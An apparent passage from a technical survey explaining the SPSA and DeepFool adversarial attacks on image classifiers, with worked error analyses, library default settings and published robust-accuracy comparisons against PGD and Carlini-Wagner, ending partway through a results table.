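Every entry of this estimate is either g·v or −g·v, so its squared length is D(g·v)². Averaged over all sign vectors, (g·v)² equals ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, because the cross terms cancel. The average squared length of the estimate is therefore D‖g‖². Since the estimate averages to g, its expected squared error is D‖g‖² − ‖g‖², or (D − 1)‖g‖². Averaging n independent estimates divides this by n, so

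expected squared error / ‖g‖² = (D − 1) / n.

In the example, D is 3 and ‖g‖² is 14, so a single vector should have an average squared error of 28. The four cases in the table have squared errors of 30, 14, 50 and 18, which do average 28.

With n = 8,192, the number in the published settings, the ratio is about 0.37 for CIFAR-10 and about 18 for ImageNet. So on ImageNet the error in the estimate is more than four times as long as the gradient itself. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is a more useful figure, because Adam largely discards length. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In many dimensions the error is nearly at right angles to the gradient, which gives

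cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (D − 1)/n).

This is about 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.23 for ImageNet.

An attack can make substantial progress even with a cosine of 0.23. If the entries of the gradient are roughly normally distributed, the estimate has the correct sign for about 57% of the 150,528 entries on ImageNet, compared with 83% of entries on CIFAR-10. Even a small majority adds up over that many entries. Under the same assumption, one sign step along the estimate lowers a linear loss by 23% as much as a sign step along the true gradient. Later steps use fresh random vectors, so their errors tend to cancel while their progress accumulates. Adam's momentum also reduces the error. With the usual decay rate of 0.9 and a constant gradient, it would divide the squared error by 19 and raise the ImageNet cosine to about 0.71. A real gradient changes from step to step, so the true benefit is smaller.

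Estimating a gradient with random vectors doesn't always take fewer evaluations than changing one number at a time. On CIFAR-10, 8,192 vectors take 16,384 evaluations, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.85. Changing one number at a time takes 6,144 evaluations and, on a smooth loss, gives a nearly exact gradient. SPSA's advantage is that it can take a step before it has a good estimate. On ImageNet it can take 18 rough steps with the evaluations that one-at-a-time differences need for a single gradient, and on either dataset an attacker can choose a much smaller n. Random vectors also change the image more: with δ = 0.01, they move a CIFAR-10 image by 0.55 in l2, against 0.01 when only one number changes, and a defence that rounds or compresses its input may erase a change to a single number.

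### Settings and cost

Uesato and colleagues used δ = 0.01, an Adam learning rate of 0.01, at most 100 iterations and a batch size of 8,192. They stopped early once the margin fell below −5. These settings make sense for pixel values between 0 and 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, a learning rate of 0.01 would move a pixel by a total of only about 1 over 100 steps, far short of a budget of 8.

The learning rate is large relative to the budgets. On ImageNet, where the budget was 2/255 (about 0.008), a single step can move a pixel value from its original value to the edge of the budget. On CIFAR-10, where the budget was 8/255, this takes four steps. The probes at xₜ ± δv can lie outside the budget because only the image that the attack returns has to stay within it.

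The meaning of "batch size" is less clear. In the printed algorithm, n is the number of random vectors, and each needs two forward passes. The paper's appendix likewise describes the batch size as the number of finite-difference estimates used for each step. But CleverHans defines the true batch size as the number of inputs the model evaluates for each update, and its later documentation, *attacks module*, keeps that definition. The same batch size would then mean half as many vectors, since each vector requires two inputs.

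| Meaning of a batch of 8,192 | Vectors per step | Forward passes per step | Forward passes in 100 steps | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 8,192 | 16,384 | 1,638,400 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Evaluated inputs | 4,096 | 8,192 | 819,200 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

The paper's wording supports the first row, but the second row is correct if the experiments ran on the code that CleverHans documents. Either way, SPSA uses at most about a million forward passes per image, while 100 steps of PGD take 100 forward and 100 backward passes. SPSA typically uses far fewer than its maximum, because many attacks finished in fewer than ten iterations. It runs to the limit on images where the attack fails, so it needs the most computation on robust models.

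Uesato and colleagues chose such a large batch for reliability. When they held the total number of evaluations constant, the attack took longer to find its first adversarial examples with large batches but found more in the end. They suggest a smaller batch for an attacker who has to pay for each query.

Later papers used different settings. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) kept the batch of 8,192 but cut the iterations to 40. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which tests classifiers built on measures of similarity between images, used 16 samples for most models and 32 for some. Its images have 784 numbers, so if each sample is one vector, the cosines are about 0.14 and 0.20. Both are lower than the cosine for CIFAR-10 at the original settings, even though CIFAR-10 images are about four times as large.

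### NES and ZOO

Before settling on SPSA, Uesato and colleagues compared it with two other gradient-free attacks. Natural evolution strategies (NES) probes in random directions, as SPSA does, but draws the entries of each direction vector from a normal distribution. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time and updates each coordinate separately with Adam.

Each attack ran for up to 300 iterations against an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network with 75% accuracy. The attacks used 100 random test images and a perturbation budget of 2/255. The figures below are the network's accuracy after each attack. The cosines come from the formula above, with the batch size as the number of vectors.

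| Batch size | Cosine for SPSA | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.04 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 0.06 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0.23 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

These figures must be accuracies, as the text of the paper's caption indicates, although the caption calls them attack success rates. If they were success rates, the attacks would get worse with more computation and eventually never succeed. Counted over all images, SPSA's success rate rises from 71% to 100%.

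Even at the smallest batch size, where the estimated direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, SPSA fools the network on most of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. An inefficient search is enough because an undefended classifier can be fooled with a small part of the perturbation budget. Fooling an adversarially trained network takes more of the budget, so the same noise in the gradient estimate lowers the success rate more.

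SPSA and NES differ by at most one image in a hundred because their estimates are almost equally noisy. The relative squared error is (D − 1)/n for SPSA and (D + 1)/n for NES, which is practically the same with D = 150,528 dimensions. NES also avoids the problem of entries near zero, because it multiplies by its normal vectors instead of dividing by them.

Hayes (2018) found the same on a harder task in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*. The attacks had to make an ImageNet classifier choose the class to which it assigned the lowest probability, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most a million queries. Attacks using sign, normal and uniform vectors each succeeded on all 1,000 images, with median query counts between about 14,000 and 20,000.

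The number of coordinates in an image partly explains ZOO's poor results. If each finite difference covers one coordinate, a batch of 256 over 300 iterations covers 76,800, only half of the numbers in the image. A batch of 512 can reach each number about once, and a batch of 8,192 about 16 times. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ZOO, since Uesato and colleagues left out the techniques its designers used on ImageNet to choose important coordinates and to search in fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-10, where images have far fewer coordinates, all three attacks reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0% within 32,768 evaluations, and SPSA had reduced it to below 5% after 2,048.

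Hayes also tested a version of SPSA that evaluates f on only one side of x for each vector and compares the result with f(x), which all the vectors share. This nearly halves the number of evaluations.

| Version of SPSA | δ | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 |
| Two-sided | 0.001 | 100% | 17,442 |
| Two-sided | 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 |
| One-sided | 0.01 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
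| One-sided | 0.001 | 91.59% | 23,816 |
| One-sided | 0.0001 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

At the smallest δ, the one-sided version needs about half as many queries, as expected. At δ = 0.01, the value in the published attack, it fails nine times in ten, probably because the loss is curved. A step of δ changes a curved loss by a linear part proportional to δ and a curved part proportional to δ². The curved part is the same in both directions, so the two-sided difference cancels it. In the one-sided difference it remains as noise that grows with δ, and because each vector changes all 268,203 numbers in one of Hayes's images at once, this noise can outweigh the linear part. An evaluator who switches to one-sided differences to save queries also has to reduce δ.

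### What finite differences detect and gradients miss

An exact gradient describes how the loss changes over an infinitely small distance, while SPSA measures how it changes when every coordinate moves by δ. The exact gradient is more informative on a smooth loss, but some losses behave very differently at the two scales.

A defence with steps is the clearest case. Suppose it rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before classifying the image, and the margin rises by 1 for each unit of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.503 becomes 0.50, and so does any value close to it, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD cannot move. With δ = 0.01, SPSA compares 0.513, which rounds to 0.52, with 0.493, which rounds to 0.50. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by 2δ gives the correct slope of 1. With δ = 0.001, both probes would round to 0.50 and the estimated slope would be zero. At this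 δ, a boundary would fall between the probes for about one pixel in ten, and the estimate there would be ten times too large. The average over pixels would still be right, but the estimate would be much noisier. Two-sided differences are insensitive to δ on the undefended network that Hayes attacked, but they are sensitive to it when a defence has steps.

JPEG compression is similar because it rounds an image's frequency components. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on a defence of this kind because they could query the whole pipeline without differentiating it. SPSA also works when a gradient exists in principle but vanishes during backpropagation through a long computation, as long as the outputs still change with the input.

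Fine oscillation causes a different problem, in which the gradient is large but misleading. For example, the loss f(x) = −x + 0.001 sin(5000x) has a downward slope of 1 with a tiny ripple on top. The ripple never shifts the loss by more than 0.001, but it oscillates so quickly that the exact slope swings between −6 and +4. The slope is positive at about 44% of points, where an attacker who followed it would step in the wrong direction. A two-sided difference with δ = 0.01 always gives a slope between −1.1 and −0.9, because the ripple contributes at most 0.002 to the numerator.

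Uesato and colleagues suggest that SPSA may sometimes reach better minima than a search with exact gradients, because it estimates the slope of the loss over a distance δ instead of at a single point. They also cite a proof that SPSA's randomness lets it converge to the global minimum under certain conditions, but they accept that these conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks. The proof is therefore weak support for the attack in practice. The argument about slope is more direct, since it requires only that the slope over δ differ from the slope at a point.

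### What defeats SPSA

Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that some defences can fool gradient-free attacks, just as others fool gradient-based ones. SPSA depends on the difference between two outputs, so it fails if that difference is exactly zero or comes mainly from something other than the perturbation.

If a model thresholds its output and returns only a label, SPSA's two probes nearly always produce the same label, so the gradient estimate is zero except very close to the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues note that SPSA and similar attacks need confidence values for this reason. An attacker facing such a model needs a decision-based attack, which uses only labels. An evaluator with full access can often avoid the problem by reading the logits before the threshold.

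Saturated outputs have the same effect if the attacker sees probabilities instead of logits. If the true class leads by 20 in the logits, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and a probe that reduced the lead to 19.9 would not change it. The same rounding can leave PGD without a cross-entropy gradient. Rounding the probabilities to a few decimal places, as some online services might, would hide much larger changes in the lead.

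Randomised models add noise that the attacker's own perturbation did not cause. If the model draws new random numbers for every evaluation, the two losses differ even when the inputs are identical. Let σ be the standard deviation of this variation in the loss. The relative squared error then becomes approximately

(D / n) · [ 1 + σ² / (2δ²‖g‖²) ].

The second term in the brackets compares the model's randomness with δ‖g‖, the typical change in the loss when a probe moves the image one way. If a probe typically changes the margin by 0.1 and the randomness changes it by 0.5, the brackets come to 13.5, so the attack needs 13.5 times as many vectors for the same accuracy. A larger δ reduces the noise quickly, but on a curved loss it also makes the estimate a less accurate measure of the slope at the current image. Spall designed the method for noisy measurements, and enough averaging removes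 the noise, so a randomised defence slows SPSA without making it impossible. But an attack with the usual settings may stop long before it has averaged enough. An attacker with gradients can average over the model's random draws directly, without dividing their noise by a small δ.

Poor tuning can weaken the attack just as much, even against an undefended model. By default, Torchattacks runs SPSA for one iteration, starting from the original image with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam's first step changes each pixel value by the learning rate, so the attack uses only about a third of a budget of 8/255. The library's default of 128 samples means 128 random vectors, each evaluated twice, which gives a cosine of about 0.20 with the true gradient on CIFAR-10. CleverHans also defaults to 128, but according to its documentation this is the number of evaluated inputs, which would mean 64 vectors and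 a cosine of 0.14.

The ARES attack library uses 10 samples by default. Its code treats the "number of iterations", 20 by default, as a limit on the total number of samples, so drawing 10 at a time gives two steps. On CIFAR-10, the gradient estimate at each step has a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with the true gradient.

The stopping rule can also change the result. Without early stopping, SPSA can find an adversarial example and then move away from it, as PGD can when it returns only the last point of its search. CleverHans has no recommended loss threshold for stopping, but according to CleverHans, a threshold of 0 guarantees that the attack returns any success it finds. This threshold also usually makes the attack much faster, although checking the loss takes an extra evaluation at every step.

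## How the DeepFool attack works

Unlike SPSA, which estimates the gradient, DeepFool computes it exactly and uses it to calculate the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, one formula gives the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies that formula repeatedly to attack neural networks.

### The linear case with two classes

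A linear binary classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks one class when f is positive and the other when f is negative. The boundary is the plane where f = 0. Adding a perturbation r to x changes f by w·r, so x + r lies on the boundary when w·r = −f(x).

Any r has a part along w and a part at right angles to w. Only the part along w changes f, and the other part just adds length. The shortest perturbation is therefore r = cw for some number c. Substituting this gives c‖w‖² = −f(x), so

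r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. This is the projection of x onto the plane.

The toy classifier with the margin 0.52 − a + 0.5b has w = (−1, 0.5) and ‖w‖² = 1.25. At the image (0.50, 0.20) the margin is 0.12, so r = −0.096 × (−1, 0.5) = (0.096, −0.048). The l2 norm of r is 0.107, the same minimum that the Carlini-Wagner attack reached once c was large enough, but DeepFool reaches it in one step and has no constant to tune.

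### Curved boundaries and Newton's method

A neural network isn't linear, but near the current image xᵢ it behaves roughly as if it were:

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r.

The gradient takes the place of w, and the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, x₀.
2. Compute f and its gradient at the current image.
3. Move to the boundary of the linear approximation: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².
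4. If the label is still the original one, go back to step 2.
5. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 because the steps often converge to the boundary itself, where the two classes tie. On the toy classifier, this moves the margin from 0 to −0.0024, just enough to change the label. Later work, including *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), has kept the original factor.

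With a single variable, step 3 becomes x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. An image has thousands of variables but only one equation, so there are infinitely many solutions. DeepFool takes the shortest step that solves the linearised equation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the normal flow method. They also describe it as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size.

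Newton's method converges very quickly close to a solution, which helps explain why DeepFool needs so few steps. But it can converge to any zero of the function, not necessarily the one nearest the starting point. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives conditions under which DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary: the gradient must change slowly and not get too small, and the boundary must be close. The result doesn't guarantee that DeepFool reaches the closest point on the boundary. The 2015 paper had already described the algorithm as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the minimum perturbation.

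### More than two classes

With several classes there are several boundaries, and DeepFool steps towards the one that looks nearest. Let c be the class that the model gave the original image, and let zₖ be the logit of class k. For every other class the attack computes

fₖ = zₖ(xᵢ) − z_c(xᵢ) and wₖ = ∇zₖ(xᵢ) − ∇z_c(xᵢ).

The linearised boundary with class k is at distance |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and moves by |fₖ| wₖ / ‖wₖ‖². It recalculates all the distances at the new point, so it may move toward a different class on the next step.

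For example, take a linear classifier with three classes and the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5), which it puts in class 1.

| Class | Logit | Value at (0.5, 0.5) | Lead over class 1 | Gradient of the lead | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a + 3b | 2.5 | | | |
| 2 | 3a + 3b − 0.7 | 2.3 | −0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 − a − b | 2.0 | −0.5 | (−3, −4) | 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 |

Class 2 has the second-highest logit, but the boundary with class 3 is nearer because class 3's logit can gain on class 1's five times as fast as class 2's can. The step is (0.5 / 25) × (−3, −4) = (−0.06, −0.08). At the new image, (0.44, 0.42), classes 1 and 3 tie at 2.14, while class 2 has 1.88. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 puts class 3 ahead by 0.01. Because the classifier is linear, this perturbation is the smallest that changes the predicted class, apart from the extra 2%.

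In the l-infinity version, the distance to class k becomes |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₁, where ‖wₖ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Every pixel moves by that distance in the direction given by the sign of its entry in wₖ. In the example, class 3 is at distance 0.5 / 7 ≈ 0.071 and class 2 is still at 0.2, so both pixels fall by 0.071. The nearest class can change with the norm, because l-infinity favours a class whose lead depends on many pixels over one whose lead depends on a few.

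Each step needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. CleverHans therefore uses only the ten classes with the highest logits by default, including the original one. This usually has little effect on the result, but it can miss the nearest boundary. In the example, an attack limited to class 2 would have returned a distance of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

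DeepFool's step size also depends on which outputs it linearises. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* both describe the algorithm in terms of class probabilities, while CleverHans uses logits. The decision boundary is the same either way, but the estimated distance to it can be very different. Suppose only two classes matter, the original class leads by 10 in the logits, and the lead changes linearly with the image. Linearising the logits gives exactly the right step. Linearising the difference in probabilities gives a step about 1,100 times too long, because the probabilities are almost flat there. Clipping to valid pixel values would limit the damage, but the perturbation would still be far larger than the minimum.

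### Why the result can be far from minimal

The function f(x, y) = 4 − x² − y² is positive inside a circle of radius 2. At the starting point (0.5, 0), f is 3.75 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool's first step has length 3.75 and ends at (4.25, 0). The label changes there, so the attack stops, although the boundary at (2, 0) is only 1.5 from the starting point. The perturbation is therefore 2.5 times as long as necessary, or slightly more after the multiplication by 1.02.

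The step is too long because f falls faster as the point moves outwards, while the linear approximation assumes a constant slope. The overshoot is larger near the centre, where the slope is smaller. From (0.1, 0), the first step has length 19.95, while the true minimum distance is 1.9.

Newton's method would correct this error if it continued, moving from 4.25 back to 2.60, then 2.07, then 2.001. DeepFool doesn't take those steps because it stops at the first point with a different label.

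In the circle example, DeepFool got only the length of the step wrong, but for f(x, y) = 1 − xy it gets the direction wrong. At (0.5, 0), f is 1 and the gradient is (0, −0.5), so DeepFool moves straight up by 2 and lands on (0.5, 2). That point is exactly on the boundary, so a shorter step in the same direction would fail. But the nearest boundary point is about (1.15, 0.87), only 1.09 from the start. DeepFool moves straight up because changing x has no effect on f at the starting point. At (0.5, 2), changing x has four times as much effect as changing y.

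The smallest l2 perturbation that reaches a smooth boundary must meet it at a right angle, unless pixel limits interfere. If it met the boundary at a slant, moving its endpoint along the boundary could shorten it. In this example, the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the boundary's normal (the direction at right angles to the boundary) is 0.24. For the smallest perturbation, it would be 1.

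### Limits of the design

DeepFool takes the shortest step from its current point, with no pull back towards the original image. This is the main weakness that Croce and Hein (2019) identify in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They describe DeepFool as very fast but low in quality, and their FAB attack adds a pull towards the original image, a move back after each success, and random restarts. DeepFool also always starts from the original image, so running it again gives the same result, and more computation can't improve an adversarial example once it has found one.

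DeepFool has no perturbation budget either, so its success rate at a budget ε is normally calculated by counting the perturbations no longer than ε. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) instead shrinks any longer perturbation to length ε. In the circle example with a budget of 2, DeepFool's perturbation of about 3.8 is a failure under the first method but a success under the second, because the shortened perturbation ends at (2.5, 0), outside the circle. Shrinking cannot lower the success rate, because it doesn't change perturbations already within the budget. It helps most when DeepFool has gone well past the boundary, since shrinking a perturbation that barely crosses usually restores the original label.

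The basic algorithm can produce invalid images because it ignores the limits on pixel values. CleverHans clips the image to the valid range at every step, but it doesn't adjust the other pixels to compensate. Suppose f = 1.4 − a − b and the image is (0.95, 0.25), where f is 0.2. DeepFool moves the image to (1.05, 0.35), and clipping changes this to (1, 0.35), where f is still 0.05. Each later step only halves f, even though the classifier is linear. Solving for the nearest valid boundary point would give (1, 0.4) in one step.

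DeepFool is untargeted because it moves the input towards whichever class appears nearest. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, note that this distinguishes it from most of the library's other attacks. An attacker can easily make it targeted by stepping towards the boundary with a chosen class at every iteration.

DeepFool stops when the label differs from the model's original prediction, not from the true label, so it may push an image that the model already misclassifies into its correct class. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, and their version compares the new label with the true label instead.

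The CleverHans implementation of DeepFool stops after 50 steps by default and returns the current image even if the label hasn't changed. A small perturbation therefore doesn't prove that the attack succeeded, so the evaluator has to run the returned images through the model again.

Finally, DeepFool needs useful gradients. If the gradient is zero, the formula divides by zero, and if it is tiny for reasons unrelated to the distance to the boundary, the step is far too long. However, DeepFool on logits can avoid one common form of gradient masking, the vanishing cross-entropy gradients that large logits cause. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both f and its gradient by 100, and these factors cancel in the step. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of masking can defeat geometric attacks like theirs and DeepFool, and that such attacks are harder to adapt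 to a particular defence than attacks built around a loss.

### The results of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient. Szegedy and colleagues' attack uses the numerical optimiser L-BFGS to solve a series of problems that balance small perturbation size against misclassification. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's l2 length to the image's, and the time to attack one image.

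| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
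| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

DeepFool's perturbations were roughly a fifth as long as FGSM's on the smaller datasets, and the gap was much wider on ImageNet. They were slightly shorter than L-BFGS's, and DeepFool was more than 30 times as fast. It usually needed fewer than three iterations. The running times come from a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration, except those for the two ImageNet networks, which come from a modest graphics card.

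The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage. FGSM used the same ε for every image on a given network, set to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images got a larger perturbation than they needed. FGSM is also an l-infinity attack, but the table measures its perturbations in l2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in l-infinity on the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool's narrow win over L-BFGS was more impressive, because L-BFGS was a serious attempt to find the smallest perturbation.

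DeepFool is now a weak reference attack, but its designers called it "simple and accurate" in their paper's title and recommended it in the conclusion as a reliable way to estimate minimal perturbations. They also warned against measuring robustness with a weaker attack. When they trained the Network in Network model further on FGSM examples, its robustness appeared to improve more when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool. FGSM also did not show that robustness had fallen after the first extra pass through the data.

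In a related experiment, five extra passes of training on DeepFool examples raised robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. Robustness was also measured with DeepFool, so some of the gain may mean only that DeepFool had become worse at finding the decision boundary.

### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether DeepFool's perturbations are minimal by scaling them down after attacking a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10. A minimal perturbation should fail if it is shortened at all. DeepFool's success rate dropped sharply only when the perturbations were scaled to about 90% of their original length, so many had overshot the decision boundary by far more than the 2% that DeepFool adds deliberately.

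They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal. It averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small, old network, 0.14 for the ResNet-18, and 0.21 for the larger WRN-28-10. On the two modern networks, DeepFool's perturbations were nearly parallel to the boundary where they crossed it, as in the example with 1 − xy.

Their attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection that corrects the direction.

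1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the label changes. Let r be the total perturbation from the original image.
2. Compute w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit, at the point just reached. This approximates the boundary's normal.
3. Replace r with its component along w, which is (r·w) w / ‖w‖².
4. If the resulting image still has the original label, go back to step 1 and continue from there. Otherwise stop.
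5. Search along the line back to the original image for the point where the label changes.

The projection always starts from the original image, so it pulls the perturbed image back toward the original, which DeepFool does not do. The projection can't lengthen the perturbation and shortens it most when the angle is worst.

In the example with 1 − xy, the projection changes DeepFool's perturbation from (0, 2) to (0.47, 0.12). This is too short to cross the boundary, so DeepFool runs again and reaches the point (1.08, 1.02), with a total perturbation length of 1.17. A second projection gives the perturbation (0.78, 0.83), which still crosses the boundary and has length 1.14. The line search shortens it to 1.10. The true minimum is 1.09, and DeepFool alone gives 2. In the circle example, the direction is already correct, so the projection changes nothing and the line search alone reduces the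 length from 3.75 to 1.5.

Projecting only after the label has changed works better than projecting earlier in the search. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone had a median perturbation of 0.15. Projecting once after every DeepFool step reduced it to 0.13, projecting three times in a row after each step reduced it to 0.14, and waiting until the label had changed reduced it to 0.10. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate, without proof, that repeated projections undo the progress towards the boundary. They also have no convergence guarantee for the whole algorithm.

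A modest amount of extra computation brings large gains. The table shows median l2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 (19) | 0.10 (32) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) |
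| Network trained for robustness, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) |

DeepFool's median distance was 1.7 to 3.9 times SuperDeepFool's. On the MNIST network, DeepFool also found no adversarial example for 6.6% of the images, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them. An l-infinity version brought similar gains, reducing the median on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues from 0.031 (about 8/255) to 0.019 (about 5/255).

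The exact size of the gain on WRN-28-10 is uncertain because the paper reports DeepFool's median there as 0.26 in one experiment and 0.19 in another. The second experiment also measured how much DeepFool improves when only a final line search is added, which takes a few forward passes.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
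| Adversarially trained, R1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained, R2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, R3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search reduced DeepFool's median perturbation size by 15% to 19% on every network. This reduction accounts for less than a third of SuperDeepFool's advantage on the standard network but nearly three quarters of it on R3. The rest comes mainly from SuperDeepFool's better direction. An evaluator who keeps DeepFool can therefore remove some of its error with little extra computation, but how much depends on the model.

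DeepFool's error also varies enough between models to distort comparisons. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Under DeepFool, the median distance rose from 0.40 without max-pooling to 0.90 with it, which would suggest that max-pooling more than doubled the network's robustness. Under SuperDeepFool, the median rose from 0.16 to 0.21, or about 30%. DeepFool's median was 2.5 times SuperDeepFool's without max-pooling and 4.3 times with it, so no single correction factor would fix both.

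## SPSA's success rates compared with PGD and Carlini-Wagner

On a model with informative gradients, SPSA should do worse than PGD, because it uses many model evaluations to get a noisy estimate of the gradient, which PGD computes exactly. Published results nearly always agree, but the size of the gap varies from under one percentage point to more than 60. The gap is the robust accuracy under SPSA minus the robust accuracy under the other attack, so a positive gap means that SPSA was weaker. All budgets are in l-infinity unless stated otherwise.

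### Early results on adversarially trained networks

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 random images with perturbations of up to 8/255. Both attacks ran for up to 100 iterations, and SPSA used a batch size of 8,192. PGD minimised the same margin loss as SPSA, using Adam from a random start. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images.

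These rounded figures imply that both attacks succeeded on about 488 images, PGD alone on about 42 and SPSA alone on about 2. These counts include images that the network already misclassified. Because both attacks used the same images, the standard error of the four-point gap is only about 0.65 points, compared with about 2.2 points if each attack had used a separate sample of 1,000 images.

Uesato and colleagues also plotted each image's final margin after PGD against its final margin after SPSA. Most points lay close to the diagonal, where the two margins are equal, and SPSA reached a much lower margin than PGD on only a few images. They took this as evidence that PGD's perturbations may be close to the worst possible on adversarially trained networks, though they called the comparison "far from conclusive".

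*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* repeated the comparison in 2019, again with a budget of 8/255, on a stronger CIFAR-10 network trained with 200,000 extra images that another network had labelled. The paper also included MultiTargeted, an attack that aims PGD at each class in turn and keeps the best result.

| Attack | Settings | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 8,192 samples, 40 iterations | 64.9% |
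| Iterative FGSM | 20 steps | 63.65% |
| Untargeted PGD | 200 steps, 20 restarts | 61.1% |
| MultiTargeted | 200 steps, 20 restarts per class | 56.3% |

The gap between SPSA and the 20-step attack was 1.25 points, compared with 3.8 for the longer PGD attack and 8.6 for MultiTargeted. A small gap can therefore mean that the gradient attack was weak.

In the paper's plot of final margins, SPSA and PGD again reached similar values on most images. Points leave the diagonal at low margins only because SPSA stopped once the margin fell below −3. But MultiTargeted left robust accuracy 4.8 points lower than PGD did. SPSA and PGD both minimised the untargeted margin, so they could reach similar margins on an image and both miss an adversarial example that a search targeting a particular class would find. This weakens the earlier argument that similar margins suggest near-worst-case perturbations.

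### Thirteen networks under SPSA, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner loss

*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports the most useful three-way comparison. It covers 13 versions of WRN-34-10, a large CIFAR-10 network, each trained with a different form of adversarial training. PGD and the attack labelled CW both took 20 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. SPSA ran for 100 iterations with 256 samples, a learning rate of 0.01 and a finite-difference step of 0.001.

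"CW" here means PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, so it uses the same norm and budget as the PGD attack. The table gives robust accuracies for seven of the networks. SDI is the paper's own addition to training, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Training method | PGD | CW loss | SPSA | Gap to PGD | Gap to CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.32% | 54.95% | 61.05% | 4.73 | 6.10 |
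| TRADES | 56.30% | 54.51% | 61.15% | 4.85 | 6.64 |
| MART | 58.10% | 54.51% | 58.91% | 0.81 | 4.40 |
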